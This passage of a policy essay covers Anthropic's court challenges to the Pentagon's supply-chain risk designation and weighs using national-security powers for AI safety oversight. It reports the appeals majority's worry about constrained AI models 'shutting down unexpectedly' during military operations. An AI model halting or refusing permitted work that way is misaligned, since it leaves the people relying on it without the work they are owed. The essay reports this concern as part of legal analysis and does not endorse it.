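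Neither law gave Hegseth all the power he had claimed. Government lawyers said in court that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. In it, an official warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government's lawyers backed away from the claim. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining reason was that officials did not trust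 a company that had criticized them in the press. The day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here".

Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and misused section 3252. She also blocked the wider bans by Trump and Hegseth. She did not dispute the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier.

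The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the 2018 law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, two of three judges upheld the designation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, and rejected the claim of retaliation. At the May hearing, the same two judges had doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, and one called AI models "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If being hard to predict is enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate any AI developer it distrusts.

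Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when the record of what Congress intended points to a different kind of threat. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

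Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, though it still sold shares to the public in November. The government kept working with Anthropic after calling it a danger. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

The Pentagon's defenders see this as a customer protecting itself. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop companies such as Boeing from using Claude in their civilian business.

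### Would the speed be worth the risk?

If a model turned out to be dangerous, officials might have only days to act, and national-security powers let them move quickly. Hegseth's ban took effect the day he announced it. A new safety regulator would probably have to give notice, hold hearings and defend itself in court before it could stop anything. But Hegseth moved that quickly partly by skipping steps the law required, as the government admitted in Lin's court. Congress could allow emergency halts that expire after, say, 30 days unless a judge extends them. Officials would keep most of that speed, and a company would not have to sue, as Anthropic did, to stop an order from lasting indefinitely.

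Secrecy is harder to do without. A test report showing exactly how a model helps someone make a pathogen would be dangerous to publish, and developers will tell officials more if their rivals can't read it. Security agencies already have cleared staff, secure rooms and intelligence about who is trying to steal model weights. But secrecy also lets officials hide bad reasons for their decisions. Lin could compare the Pentagon's memo with its emails only because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce its records. A safety agency could publish each decision and the reasons for it, and show the dangerous details only to a judge.

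Security agencies know how to vet people, protect files and catch spies, which would help a great deal with keeping model weights secure, but they have much less experience judging how a model will behave. They are also short of staff, as CFIUS has acknowledged. Specialist evaluators could use the agencies' clearances and buildings without taking over their legal powers.

Weak judicial review could in principle help safety, because a developer could not spend years in court delaying an order to stop training. Section 3252 limits what courts may review, although Lawfare, a legal commentary site, argues that the limit may cover only decisions to withhold information and cannot protect actions that go beyond the statute. Judges may defer to the government even where they have the power to intervene. In April, when the Washington court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, it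 weighed interference in an active military conflict against financial harm to "a single private company".

The same deference would protect an official who ordered a developer to remove a safeguard. This is the most serious objection to using security powers for safety, and the Anthropic case makes it more than theoretical. Within about two years, one administration used the Defense Production Act to ask for safety results and the next threatened to use it against safety restrictions.

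Supporters of strong powers can reply that a determined President will find some law to use whether or not Congress passes a new one. Anthropic's experience supports this, since Hegseth had at least three laws to choose from. Still, Congress could write a statute that lets officials require more testing or delay a release, but forbids them to order the removal of a safeguard or to use the Defense Production Act to get around that ban. Such a statute would not have saved Anthropic's contract, because the Pentagon could still have switched to a more compliant developer.
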